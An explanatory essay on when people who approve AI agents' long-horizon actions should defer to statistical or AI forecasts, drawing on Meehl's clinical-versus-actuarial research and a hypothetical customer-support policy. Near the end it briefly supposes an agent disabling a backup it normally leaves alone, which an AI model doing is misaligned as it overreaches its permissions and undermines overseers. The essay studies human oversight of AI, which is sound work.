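# When human overseers should defer to models about the long-term consequences of AI actions

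## The question, its origin and the terms needed

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software by, for example, editing files, sending messages or changing settings, while a chatbot only answers. Companies often want a person to approve what an agent does, and that person has to guess at the consequences. Some appear within minutes, but others take months or years, long after the person has to decide. For about a century, researchers have compared human predictions with those of statistical formulas, often on slow outcomes such as what a prisoner does after release. Their results are relevant to when a person approving an AI agent's action should defer to a model's prediction of its long-term effects instead of trusting their own.

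A hypothetical software company has 40,000 subscribers and an AI agent that runs its customer support. The agent proposes a new support policy. At present, a complaint about a fault goes to an engineer, which takes days. Under the new policy, the customer would get an apology, a small credit and a closed ticket within the hour. Satisfaction scores would rise this week, but the faults would remain, and customers who hit the same one for the third time may leave within the next year. A manager has to approve or refuse the policy today. The manager is an *overseer*, a person who must approve, block, rate or correct what an AI agent does.

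The policy rewrite is a *long-horizon action*, one whose important effects appear long after somebody must judge it. A long task, by contrast, is one with many steps. An agent that spends a night moving a database in four hundred steps has done a long task, but an engineer can check in the morning whether all the records arrived. The policy rewrite may take the agent only two minutes, but its important effects will appear much later. An overseer who checks the database job well has not yet shown any skill at judging the policy.

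The policy's effects would be hard to see. Suppose the company normally loses a tenth of its subscribers in a year, about 77 a week, and the new policy would raise that to 11 percent. The difference is 400 customers a year, or about eight a week. Chance alone typically moves a weekly count of 77 up or down by about nine, so nobody watching the weekly figures would notice. The yearly total would be plainly higher, but by then the company may have raised its price and a competitor may have launched a new product. The manager cannot tell whether the policy, the price or the competitor drove people away unless a comparable group of customers stayed on the old policy. If the manager rejects the new policy, nobody finds out what it would have done.

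Some of the causes do not exist yet on the day of the decision. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) makes this point about parole. A lot may depend on which old friends a parolee happens to meet in the first few days out of jail, and no file can contain that. The competitor's launch poses the same problem for the manager. Influences like these limit every method of prediction, so a poor record on slow outcomes is a reason to drop a method only if another method does better.

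A manager who refuses still has to predict. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) replied to some clinicians who had objected that their job was to change behaviour, not to forecast it. They argued that doing nothing is also an action, and that people choose an intervention because they expect it to change the odds of an outcome.

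### The parole table of 1928

The earliest comparison of the two ways of predicting behaviour that Grove and Meehl knew of followed a parole scandal in Illinois. In 1926 prisoners murdered a deputy warden during an escape, and police who searched his office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole. According to Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, the governor then appointed a commission of outside experts. One of them, the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, set out to find what distinguished men who succeeded on parole from men who failed. Burgess was not mainly a statistician, so he sat in on a colleague's statistics course to brush up.

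He listed 21 factors, including age, type of offence, previous offences and whether the man had ever held a job, then scored each one 0 or 1 and added up the scores. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Burgess also had the opinions of prison psychiatrists, who had sorted the men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. Recht gives the results for two of them, next to a rule that predicted success for anyone with at least ten favourable factors:

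| Who predicted | Correct when predicting no violation | Correct when predicting a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's tally | 86% | 51% |

Some of the margins were thin. The tally beat the first psychiatrist by only one point on successes and tied with the second on violations. But the psychiatrists had the option of answering "uncertain", which the tally lacked. They probably used it for the harder cases, and if so, their percentages overstate their accuracy.

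Accounts of the study disagree. According to extracts from his book in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, the psychologist who later made the study famous, reported that the tally was right for 76 percent of the successes it predicted and 69 percent of the failures. On those figures, both psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success and clearly worse at predicting failure. A different cut-off could explain why the accounts differ. If the rule predicts success for men with fewer favourable factors, more doubtful men join the "success" group and only the worst risks remain in the "failure" group, so predictions of success become less accurate and predictions of failure more accurate. Grove and Meehl also put the size of the study at 3,000 men and three psychiatrists, and say the usual figure of 1,000 is a slip. The psychiatrists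 do not come out ahead overall in any of these versions, but only in Recht's does the tally match or beat them on every count.

Burgess already had the outcomes when he did his counting. Meehl called the result "postdiction". Grove and Meehl think this matters little, because Burgess fixed his list of factors beforehand and did not tune any weights to improve the results.

Illinois began using the table in 1933, and one of its prisons kept the same version into the 1950s. Stevenson and Cox point out that nearly all its inputs dated from around the time of sentencing. Apart from a man's punishment record, nothing he did in prison could change his score. The factors also included nationality and a "social type" such as hobo or ne'er-do-well, so a parole board that accepted the score was also accepting those categories.

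### Gathering information and combining it

Meehl lectured on the subject in 1947 and published an expanded version of the lectures in 1954 as *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He had found 16 to 20 comparisons, depending on how strict the criteria for including them were, and in all but one the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better. He was cautious about generalizing from this result because nearly all the studies predicted success in training, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. The pattern has held up in later reviews, including *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues.

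Meehl used *clinical judgment* to mean any informal prediction that a specialist makes in their head. The term applies outside medicine too, so the manager who reads the proposed policy and thinks "this will lose us customers" is making a clinical judgment. A *mechanical* rule is a step-by-step procedure that a computer could carry out. An *actuarial* rule is a mechanical rule based on how often things happened in the past. Recht gives the tax credit as an example of a rule that is mechanical but not actuarial, because eligibility depends on an income threshold that could be set without counting past outcomes. From here on, *formula* means any fixed rule that turns recorded data into a prediction, whether or not anyone fitted it to outcomes.

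Meehl's most useful distinction is between the kind of information someone has and the way they combine it. If the manager reads fifty support transcripts, telephones three large customers and learns that most complaints trace back to one bug, the manager is gathering information. Turning that information into "a 30 percent chance that we lose more customers" is combining it, which is the step the studies tested. A formula can take human impressions as inputs. In 1941 a researcher named Wittman built a scale to predict which patients with schizophrenia would improve after electroshock therapy. Many of its 30 items were psychiatrists' own readings of the patient, some highly speculative, and the scale only added them up. So evidence against the manager's way of combining facts is not in itself a reason for the manager to stop collecting them.

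The line between the two is not always sharp. Dawes and colleagues concede that an overall impression of a case might count as one more input, or might already combine the other inputs.

Meehl also limited his comparison to questions with a short list of possible answers, where the clinician and the formula worked from the same information, in a form that a rule could process. He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. "Is this a good support policy?" is too open-ended for his comparison, so someone would first have to turn it into a question like "If we adopt this policy, will we lose more than 11 percent of our subscribers in the next twelve months?"

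### Two things people call a model

A "model" that predicts the effects of the support policy could be a formula fitted to past outcomes or an *AI forecaster*. An analyst fits the formula to several years of subscriber records to find which features of a customer's support history correlated with leaving, then applies it to the new policy. An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search and other tools, that reads a description of the policy and gives a probability.

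Recht treats "machine learning" and "AI" as newer names for actuarial prediction. That seems right for the analyst's formula but a stretch for the AI forecaster. Its developers trained it on enormous amounts of text, but nobody fitted it to the outcomes of this company's policy changes. Grove and Meehl counted a computer program as mechanical only if its predictions were exactly reproducible. By that standard, the forecaster is closer to the clinician than to Burgess's tally, because a language model can give 60 percent on one run and 45 on the next, especially if its searches turn up different pages.

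Evidence about fitted formulas does not automatically apply to AI forecasters, or the reverse. The parole studies do not show that a manager should accept a language model's probability, and a language model's good record on election questions, for example, would not show that a churn formula works. A fitted formula also needs comparable past cases, which the company may not have, while an AI forecaster can at least give an answer without them. If the forecaster and the agent that proposed the policy run on the same underlying language model, they may make the same mistakes.

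A language model can also help gather information. It could read every support transcript and mark the ones where a customer reported the same fault twice, and an ordinary formula could then combine the information.

### Deferring, overriding and keeping score

To *defer* is to use the prediction of a formula or an AI forecaster in place of one's own. Deferring applies only to the prediction. A manager who accepts a forecast of a 70 percent chance of heavier losses may still approve the policy because the company badly needs better satisfaction scores before a contract renewal. To *override* is to see the model's prediction and reject it, for instance because the manager thinks 70 percent is far too high.

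People who use both their own judgment and a model still have to choose between them when the two predictions lead to different decisions. Grove and Meehl answered the claim that no choice is needed with the example of a dental school applicant. An equation predicts that the applicant will do well, but the dean's committee predicts that the applicant will do poorly. The school can only admit or reject the applicant, so it has to act against one of the predictions.

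A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in a group of comparable cases. In a Pennsylvania study that Dawes and colleagues describe, about 25 percent of parolees counted as failures within a year. That base rate is a sensible starting point for a parolee in the group if one knows nothing else about him. The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 to reasoning about individuals this way. Even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, he argued, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80 percent chance of doing so, because his own life determines what he will do. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill later answered a similar complaint from doctors by arguing that if every patient is unique, a doctor's past experience is no guide to treatment either. Recht, who recounts both arguments, places Meehl between the two men and nearer to Hill.

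A harder problem with base rates is choosing which past cases to calculate the rate from. The manager could look at all past changes to the support policy, only those that closed tickets faster, or only those that an AI agent proposed. Each group may give a different rate, and the narrower ones may contain only two or three cases.

The *Brier score* is the most common measure for comparing forecasters who give probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the company made four earlier policy changes, and before each one the manager gave a probability that yearly losses would rise by more than a percentage point. The manager said 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and losses rose that much only after the first change. The squared differences are 0.04, 0.09,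 0.01 and 0.36, which add up to 0.50, and dividing by four gives a Brier score of 0.125. Most of that comes from the last forecast, where the manager thought a rise was more likely than not and it didn't happen.

A score of 0.125 has to be judged against alternatives. Someone who knew only that a quarter of such changes turn out badly, and so forecast 0.25 every time, would have scored 0.1875, and always forecasting 0.5 would have scored 0.25. The manager did better than both, but four forecasts are far too few to rule out luck.

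The score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If a fraction q of similar cases ends in the event and the forecaster gives them all the probability p, the average score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. The score can't be calculated until the outcome is known. The manager's forecast for the new support policy would add only one score to the average, and not until next year.

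## Why formulas tend to win, and what a person can still add

The Brier score is also the starting point for an argument that formulas win almost by definition. Recht takes the argument from decision theory, where the statistician Abraham Wald introduced it in the 1940s. The argument takes a few lines of algebra, but it applies only to certain kinds of question.

### Recht's derivation

Suppose an analyst wants to predict which of 1,000 subscribers will leave within a year. The company has some data, x, on each subscriber, such as whether they have reported the same fault twice. The outcome y is 1 if the subscriber leaves and 0 if not. A forecaster makes a prediction p for each subscriber, and a scoring rule S(p, y), fixed in advance, assigns a penalty to each prediction. The forecaster's result is the average penalty over all 1,000 subscribers.

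Now sort the customers into groups with the same x. A rule that works only from x has to give everyone in a group the same prediction, p(x). If the group contains n(x) of the N customers, and a fraction q(x) of them leave, it contributes this much to the average:

(n(x)/N) × [q(x) · S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q(x)) · S(p(x), 0)]

The average score is the sum of these terms. Each p(x) appears in only one term, so the analyst can find the best prediction for each group separately. That prediction depends only on the scoring rule and q(x). Under the Brier score, the best prediction is q(x). If the score only counts how many yes-or-no answers are right, the best prediction is "yes" whenever q(x) is above one half.

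Suppose 200 of 1,000 customers have reported the same fault twice and 60 of them leave, while 64 of the other 800 leave. The best predictions are then 30 percent for the first group and 8 percent for the second. If a fraction q of a group leaves and each member is given a probability p of leaving, the group's Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Nobody who knows only which group a customer is in can reduce the first term, which is 0.21 for the customers with repeated faults. The second term is the penalty for predicting a rate other than q. A manager who gives all 200 of them a 50 percent chance of leaving scores 0.25. A manager who says 50 percent for half of them and 10 percent for the rest, depending on mood, also scores 0.25 on average, although those predictions average 30 percent.

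Inconsistency seems to be a large part of why people are less accurate than formulas in practice. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) note that people who judge the same case twice often reach different conclusions. They cite a 1970 experiment in which a statistical model of each clinician's judgments was almost always more accurate than the clinician. The model had no extra knowledge but applied the clinician's own weights the same way every time.

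Recht uses "metrical determinism" to describe the general result that once everyone agrees how to score predictions, the score determines the best way to make them, which is why he calls the contest rigged. But the algebra doesn't guarantee that any particular formula will win. The q(x) in the derivation is the rate among the customers whose behaviour the analyst is predicting, which nobody knows until the year is over. The analyst has to estimate it from earlier customers, and Recht lists several ways to do that badly, including too few features, too many features and missing data. The derivation also doesn't cover a person who knows something beyond x, because that person can distinguish between customers the formula has to treat the same.

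### Do an agent's slow actions fit the premises?

The argument needs a short list of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, scoring by averages and a future that resembles the past.

The manager's narrow question about losing more than 11 percent of subscribers meets the first requirement, but it leaves out any harm that nobody thought to ask about. Under the new support policy, complaints no longer reach an engineer, so a fault that exposes customers' data might go unrepaired for a year. A formula for subscriber losses would not detect that fault. People still have to decide what to predict, and that work is open-ended. Kahneman and Klein recommend a method that Klein calls a premortem, in which members of a team imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why. The manager could turn each reason into a question for a formula or a forecaster.

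AI agents' plans, commands and messages are already machine-readable text, but they contain too much detail. If x is the full text of a proposal, no two proposals have the same x. Every group then has one member, q(x) is either 0 or 1, and the best prediction in hindsight is whatever happened. That is useless beforehand, so somebody has to describe proposals coarsely enough to group them. Grove and Meehl point out that even ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 possible groups. They discuss the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest group with enough cases for a stable rate, but they find it incomplete because stability is a matter of degree.

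Scoring by averages seems reasonable even for a single momentous decision, to the extent that such a decision still calls for the best available probability. Grove and Meehl defend this with the example of a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette once, with a choice of two revolvers, one holding a single live round and the other five. The prisoner would obviously pick the one with a single round, even though there will be no series of trials to average over.

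However, a good average score is poor evidence that a forecaster can spot rare, large harms. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and one of them is catastrophic. A forecaster who gave every action a 1 percent chance of catastrophe gets a Brier score of 0.00108, where lower is better. One who gave every action no chance gets a better score, 0.00100. Recht's derivation allows any scoring rule, so a company could set a much larger penalty for missing a catastrophe, but it would have to decide how much larger before seeing the results.

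The assumption most likely to fail is that the future will resemble the past. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because accuracy decays, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades after they stop working well. The problem is worse when outcomes take a long time to appear. A formula that predicts losses over twelve months can't be trained on anything an agent did less than a year ago, and by the time those results are in, the company may well have replaced the model that runs the agent.

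Grove and Meehl partly answer the concern that a formula may work less well in a new setting, though they were writing about clinics. If a formula beats clinicians by 20 percent in several studies, it can lose half of that advantage in a new clinic and still be ahead. The clinicians also learned their rules of thumb elsewhere, so those may transfer badly too. This is a good reply when the formula starts with a proven lead, but a company with four past policy changes has no such formula.

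Kahneman and Klein's conditions for building an algorithm include having a body of similar cases. An agent that issues thousands of small refunds a month will produce one, but not an agent that rewrites the refund policy once a year.

### Broken legs and the arithmetic of overriding

Meehl himself supplied the best-known case for overriding a formula. A sociologist's equation gives Professor X an 84 percent chance of going to the movies on Friday night. Then the sociologist learns that the professor broke a thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick with 84 percent. A *broken-leg case* is one with a rare, decisive fact that the formula does not take into account. Grove and Meehl concede that rarity is no reason to dismiss such facts. There may be so many different ones that together they affect a sizable share of cases.

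Their reply is that somebody has to score the overrides like any other predictions. When a person and a formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would beat the formula overall. The studies show that they seldom do, so Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians' overrides tend to be wrong. (Where a study finds a tie, the same reasoning shows only that the disagreements came out about even.)

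They also explain why the hip cast is a misleading model for most overrides. The cast is easy to see, and its effect on a person's evening plans is well understood. A clinician who overrides a parole table because of something special about the prisoner is usually unsure of both the fact and how strongly it affects the outcome. For the support policy, a letter in which the company's largest reseller promises to cancel if its complaints stop going to an engineer would be close to a broken leg. A feeling that customers will find the small credit insulting is much weaker evidence.

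Suppose a formula answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 850 right, and an overseer reverses 100 of its answers, chosen at random. About 85 right answers become wrong and about 15 wrong answers become right, so the total falls to about 780. In general, reversing k answers, of which a fraction w are wrong, changes the number of right answers by k(2w − 1). If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding helps only when the formula is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. This formula is wrong 15 percent of the time, so the overseer has to find cases where it fails more than three times as often as usual.

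A more realistic overseer would override the formula for some good reasons and some bad ones. Say 20 of the 100 overrides are real broken-leg cases, and the formula is wrong in 18 of them. In the other 80, the overseer is weighing the same facts differently, and the formula is wrong in 12 of them.

| Overrides | Formula wrong in the overridden cases | Right answers out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
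| None | – | 850 |
| 100 at random | 15 | 780 |
| 20 broken legs and 80 others | 30 | 810 |
| Only the 20 broken legs | 18 | 866 |

Grove and Meehl thought something like the third row might explain the studies' results, with the bad disagreements outweighing the good ones. If so, banning overrides would help this overseer, but setting a high bar for them would help more. In 1996, they knew of no study that had addressed the question.

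Meehl's remedy was to record how often a clinician was right when saying that a case was different, and to check that record the next time the clinician said so. Overseers of AI agents could likewise write down each override and the reason for it before they know the outcome. But this works properly only for overrides that let an action go ahead, because a blocked action has no outcome to score. To check its blocking decisions, the company could let a small random sample of those actions proceed, but only where it could tolerate the damage.

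### When one mistake costs more than the other

The break-even point of one half assumes that wrongly blocking an action costs as much as wrongly allowing it. Suppose instead that an action brings a benefit B if it does no harm and a cost C if it does, and that refusing brings nothing either way. If the probability of harm is p, the expected value of acting is (1 − p)B − pC. This is positive only when

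p < B/(B + C)

If the support policy would save the company $100,000, and heavy customer losses would cost it a net $300,000, the manager should approve the policy only if the probability of those losses is below 25 percent. If the losses would cost a net $9.9 million, the threshold is 1 percent.

Many disagreements between a person and a formula don't change the decision once there is a threshold for refusing. If the threshold is a 25 percent chance of heavy losses, and the formula gives 70 percent while the manager thinks 40, the manager should refuse either way.

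When an action's potential harm is much larger than its benefit, an overseer also needs much stronger grounds to allow an action the formula would block than to block one it would allow. Suppose the harm is nine times as large as the benefit, so the threshold for blocking is a 10 percent chance of harm. Blocking actions that the formula would allow improves results if more than 10 percent of them would have done harm. Allowing actions that the formula would block improves results only if fewer than 10 percent of them do harm, so the formula has to be wrong in over 90 percent of these cases.

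If a company sets its formula to flag only harms that are more likely than not, and its overseers block anything with a 10 percent risk of harm, the overseers will catch more harms simply because they are stricter. This doesn't show that cautious people foresee harm better than formulas, since a formula that gives probabilities can use the 10 percent threshold too.

Very low thresholds are hard for anyone to apply. With a threshold of 1 percent, the decision may depend on whether the risk is 0.5 percent or 2 percent. In 200 completed cases, the company would expect one harm at the lower rate and four at the higher, and it could easily see two at either rate. If each outcome takes a year to appear, it may take a very long time to learn from track records whose estimates of small risks to trust.

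### Testing whether a person knows something extra

A person can be less accurate than a formula and still know something useful. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in which an outcome depends on a recorded quantity X and an unrecorded one, U. An algorithm uses X precisely. An expert sees both but registers only whether each is high or low, and predicts erratically. The algorithm may be far more accurate, yet the expert's predictions contain information about U that no algorithm trained on X could supply. Another expert might use only X, just as crudely, and add nothing. Comparing each expert's accuracy with the algorithm's would not reliably show which expert has the extra information.

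However experienced a person is, their judgment adds something to the recorded data, x, only if the cases that worry them turn out worse than other cases with the same x.

The test uses pairs of cases with the same x, or nearly the same. The researchers add up the expert's errors over all the pairs. Then they toss a coin for each pair, swap the expert's two predictions if it lands heads, and add up the errors again. They repeat this shuffling, say, 1,000 times. If the expert had no information beyond x, the real predictions should do no better than a typical shuffled set. If the real predictions do better than nearly all of the shuffled sets, the expert could tell apart cases that look identical in the data.

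Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding. The formula was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine inputs, including blood tests, blood pressure and pulse. A patient counted as needing hospital care if they required an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42 percent met this definition.

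The doctors hospitalized 86 percent of the patients, including 99 percent of those who needed care, but only 55 percent of their decisions were right. Admitting everyone with a score above 1, in line with medical guidelines, would have included 98 percent of those who needed care and been right for 60 percent of patients. Admitting only those with a score above 7, the most accurate cut-off, would have been right for 79 percent of patients but would have meant sending home more than a quarter of those who needed care. Few doctors would accept that, which is another reason not to judge them by accuracy alone.

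On these figures, the doctors look no better than the score. But the researchers also formed 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine inputs to the score. In 44 pairs, the doctors had hospitalized one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need care. The doctors had hospitalized the right patient in 42 of the 44. A result like that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The doctors may have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not part of the score.

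The result is strong evidence that the doctors had extra knowledge, with two reservations. First, being in hospital may itself make a patient more likely to get an urgent procedure, which would make the doctors' choices look better than they were. Alur and colleagues argue that the hospitals' division of labour reduces this problem, since a specialist usually decides on the procedure, but the test does not account for decisions that influence outcomes. Second, the test compared the doctors' judgment with only nine numbers about each patient. An AI forecaster that read the patient's whole file might also find the blood thinners, if they had been recorded.

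Companies could run the same test on overseers. Alur and colleagues point out that x can be an algorithm's prediction, so a company could pair actions that its AI forecaster gave the same probability of harm, then check whether the overseer had been more worried about the one that went wrong. The overseer would have to record a rating in advance, and both actions would have to go ahead. The test would also need many cases. In the hospital data, 100 pairs contained only six informative ones, which split five to one, a result that could have been luck. With 250 pairs the split was twelve to one, which was convincing. An agent that makes a few large policy changes a year would never produce that many pairs.

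In a follow-up, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) present a method for finding the kinds of cases where a person helps. It sorts cases into groups within which no algorithm of a chosen type can predict the outcome much better than chance, then uses human judgments only in the groups where they still track the outcome. In diagnosing collapsed lungs from X-rays, doctors were no better than the algorithms on average, but their judgment could improve predictions for nearly 30 percent of patients, and the method could identify these patients in advance.

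Human judgment also added a lot when several models agreed. This supports human review when an agent and its forecaster run on the same underlying model. But doctors diagnose a collapsed lung that already exists. Predicting a year-long effect on customers is a different task, so the doctors' success is at best a hopeful sign for human review of such forecasts.

Two theoretical papers suggest when a person and a model together do better than either alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, by Byun and Wilder (2026), shows that if a model tends to err in the opposite direction from the person, the person can combine the two predictions in a way guaranteed to improve decisions on average. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) measures a model's value by how much it adds to what the person already knows. A model can therefore become much more accurate without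 helping the person, if it improves only on things the person already knew. The same should apply to what a person adds to a model, so an overseer who spends an hour rereading the log the forecaster already used is likely to add less than one who spends it phoning three customers.

### Can overseers develop good intuition about slow effects?

Kahneman and Klein started with opposite views of expert judgment. Klein had studied fire commanders. They usually consider only one plan, which they recognize from years of earlier fires, and imagine carrying it out to see whether it will work. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, and stayed sure even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

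Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about when to trust intuition, but they settled on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough that signs visible now reliably relate to what happens later, and the person needs long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders and neonatal nurses meet both conditions. Confidence is not a useful sign of skill, because people with unskilled intuitions can feel just as sure.

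Overseers of long-horizon actions will usually fail the second condition. Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback that professionals get on their long-term judgments as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", and the support manager's feedback is all three. Collins's course text *Expertise* gives the example of a manager who judges possible mergers and will see few with clear results in a whole career.

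Quick feedback can even do harm if it is about the wrong thing. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for situations where experience teaches false lessons. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. The support manager is at some risk of learning a false lesson too. Satisfaction scores rise within a week whenever tickets close faster, so a manager who keeps approving policies that speed up closure sees one apparent success after another, while the customers who will leave over unrepaired faults have not yet done so.

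Expertise in a neighbouring task doesn't solve the problem. An engineer who is very good at checking an agent's database work may feel equally sure about the support policy. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some of a job's tasks but not others, and think it is normal among professionals.

Overseers could avoid some of the delay by practising on old cases. They would read past proposals with the outcomes hidden, predict the outcomes and check them immediately. This requires a good archive, and it can't make an irregular environment regular. Kahneman and Klein think that long-term political events are close to unpredictable for everyone. Subscriber losses in a stable business are probably much more regular, though the effect of an untried policy is less so. Where there are weak regularities, Kahneman and Klein expect an algorithm to do better than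 a person, because it can detect weak signals and uses them consistently.

Overseers can plausibly learn to notice when a situation doesn't fit the usual pattern. Kahneman and Klein think experts can be good at this, even though they are bad at telling which of their own hunches to trust. An engineer who has read thousands of agent logs might notice that the agent has turned off a backup it normally leaves alone. Other people can check that, and it could well be a "broken leg", an unusual fact that justifies overriding the formula. But Kahneman and Klein, like Recht, warn that people become complacent when they mostly follow an algorithm. An overseer who has approved the last 500 actions on a formula's advice may no longer be reading the logs closely enough to notice the backup.

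## Studies that compared experts with formulas on the same cases

The usual way to find out whether experts predict better than a formula is to have both predict the same cases and count how often each is right. The support company could do this with old records. It would take the files of 500 people who were subscribers two years ago, remove everything written after that date, and ask a support manager to predict who would leave within twelve months. An analyst would run the same files through a formula built on other customers. The company already knows who left, so it could score both immediately. The manager would not see the formula's answers, because seeing them may change the manager's own predictions.

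### The main reviews

In 2000, Grove and colleagues published the largest review of such studies. Grove and Meehl had described its methods and main count in 1996. The reviewers searched for English-language studies since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or health and reported results for at least one human judge and one mechanical rule. They found 136 studies containing 617 separate comparisons. The topics included parole violation, business failures, kinds of jaundice and football results.

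The reviewers left out studies in which the clinicians and the formula predicted for different people, since one group might have been easier to predict. They also dropped some studies in which only the clinicians could decline to answer, an option that Burgess's psychiatrists had. In most of the included studies, the clinicians had more information than the formula, and in none did they have less. The reviewers also excluded studies that gave no accuracy figures and reported only that the two methods did not differ significantly, which probably removed some ties.

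For each remaining study, they took the median difference between the human and mechanical predictions. They counted one side as better if its lead was at least equivalent to the gap between 60 and 50 percent correct. By that standard, formulas did better in 64 studies, clinicians did better in eight, and the other 64 were roughly tied. In the 2000 article, Grove and colleagues put the formulas' average advantage at about 10 percent. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of studies and clinicians in 6 to 16 percent.

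In about half of the studies, accuracy was about the same whether an expert or a formula made the predictions. Grove and Meehl think ties should count for the formula because it usually costs less. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. The lower cost is a good reason to use a formula that already exists, but a weaker reason for a company to build one for a single decision.

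A later review, limited to mental health practitioners, drew 92 effects from 67 studies published over 56 years and found statistical methods somewhat more accurate overall. In the strictest set of studies, which supplied 48 of the effects, the advantage was 13 percent. The two reviews cover much of the same literature, so the later one is not really independent confirmation.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 17 studies, with 25 separate samples, of predictions about employees and students. In nearly all of these, the experts had at least the information the formula used, and they often knew the job and the organization well. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and what happened. A correlation of 0 means the predictions were no help, and 1 means a perfect match.

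| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

If predictions and performance both follow bell curves, predictions that correlate at 0.44 with performance identify the better of two randomly chosen employees about 65 percent of the time. At a correlation of 0.28, the figure is about 59 percent. The difference is modest for any one pair, but it adds up for a firm that hires hundreds of people.

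However, the 0.44 looks too high. Kuncel and colleagues list nine samples for job performance. Averaging them, with larger samples counting for more, gives 0.28 for the experts, as reported, but only about 0.38 for the formulas. The formulas would still be ahead, but by about a third instead of more than half. The problem seems confined to job performance, since the same calculation roughly reproduces the reported figures for grades and other academic achievement.

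Most of this evidence is old. The 25 samples date from 1943 to 2003. A more recent review of suicide prediction covered clinical judgment, rating scales and machine learning, but it compared results across separate studies of different patients, so differences between the patients could explain some of the differences between the methods.

### Two studies that the formulas won or tied

In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin published a study that compared counsellors with a formula at predicting the grades of new college students. The formula used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both, along with more aptitude and achievement tests, a personality inventory, a test of vocational interests and notes from a preliminary interview. They also had an eight-page form that covered topics such as hobbies and whether the student had a quiet place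 to study. They then interviewed each student before classes began.

For women, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with actual grades, and the counsellors' had 0.69. For men, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.35. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in grades that the predictions account for, so among the men the formula accounted for about 20 percent and the counsellors for about 12 percent. On average, the additional material did not make the counsellors' predictions better than the formula's. Some of it may have been useful, but if so, they lost as much by combining it badly.

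In Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy, a scale made up largely of psychiatrists' impressions beat the psychiatric staff's predictions by a much wider margin. The staff made their predictions at a conference before treatment, and staff met afterwards to judge how far each patient had improved. Grove and Meehl report that the scale was right for 90 percent of the 56 patients who went into remission, and the psychiatrists for 52 percent. For the 139 who did not improve, the figures were 85 and 49 percent. Across all 343 patients, their results by outcome work out to about 81 percent for the scale and 45 percent for the psychiatrists.

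Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's earlier predictions influenced how they judged the results, which would have made the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were. Wittman also took the scale's weights from earlier research rather than fitting them to these patients. Even so, a 36-point lead is far above the average in the reviews, so it is a poor guide to what a typical formula would gain.

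### Where experts won

The experts predicted better than the formula in one of the 25 samples that Kuncel and colleagues collected. In that sample, from a 1964 study by Robertson and Hall, faculty ratings of 38 students had a correlation of 0.74 with their later academic achievement, compared with 0.54 for a formula based on test scores and college record. With so few students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.86 for the faculty and from 0.27 to 0.73 for the formula.

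This small study is one of only three samples behind the near-tie for "other academic achievement" in the table. Without it, the experts' average falls from 0.46 to about 0.38, while the formulas' average stays at about 0.47.

The eight expert wins that Grove and Meehl counted had no obvious feature in common, such as a shared field or profession. This disappointed the reviewers, who had hoped to identify areas where clinicians do better. Grove and Meehl attributed the wins to chance and to the extra information clinicians often had. Chance is a plausible explanation for eight wins in 136 studies but a poor one for the whole pattern, because if the two methods were equally good, clinicians should have won about half of the 72 studies that had a clear winner.

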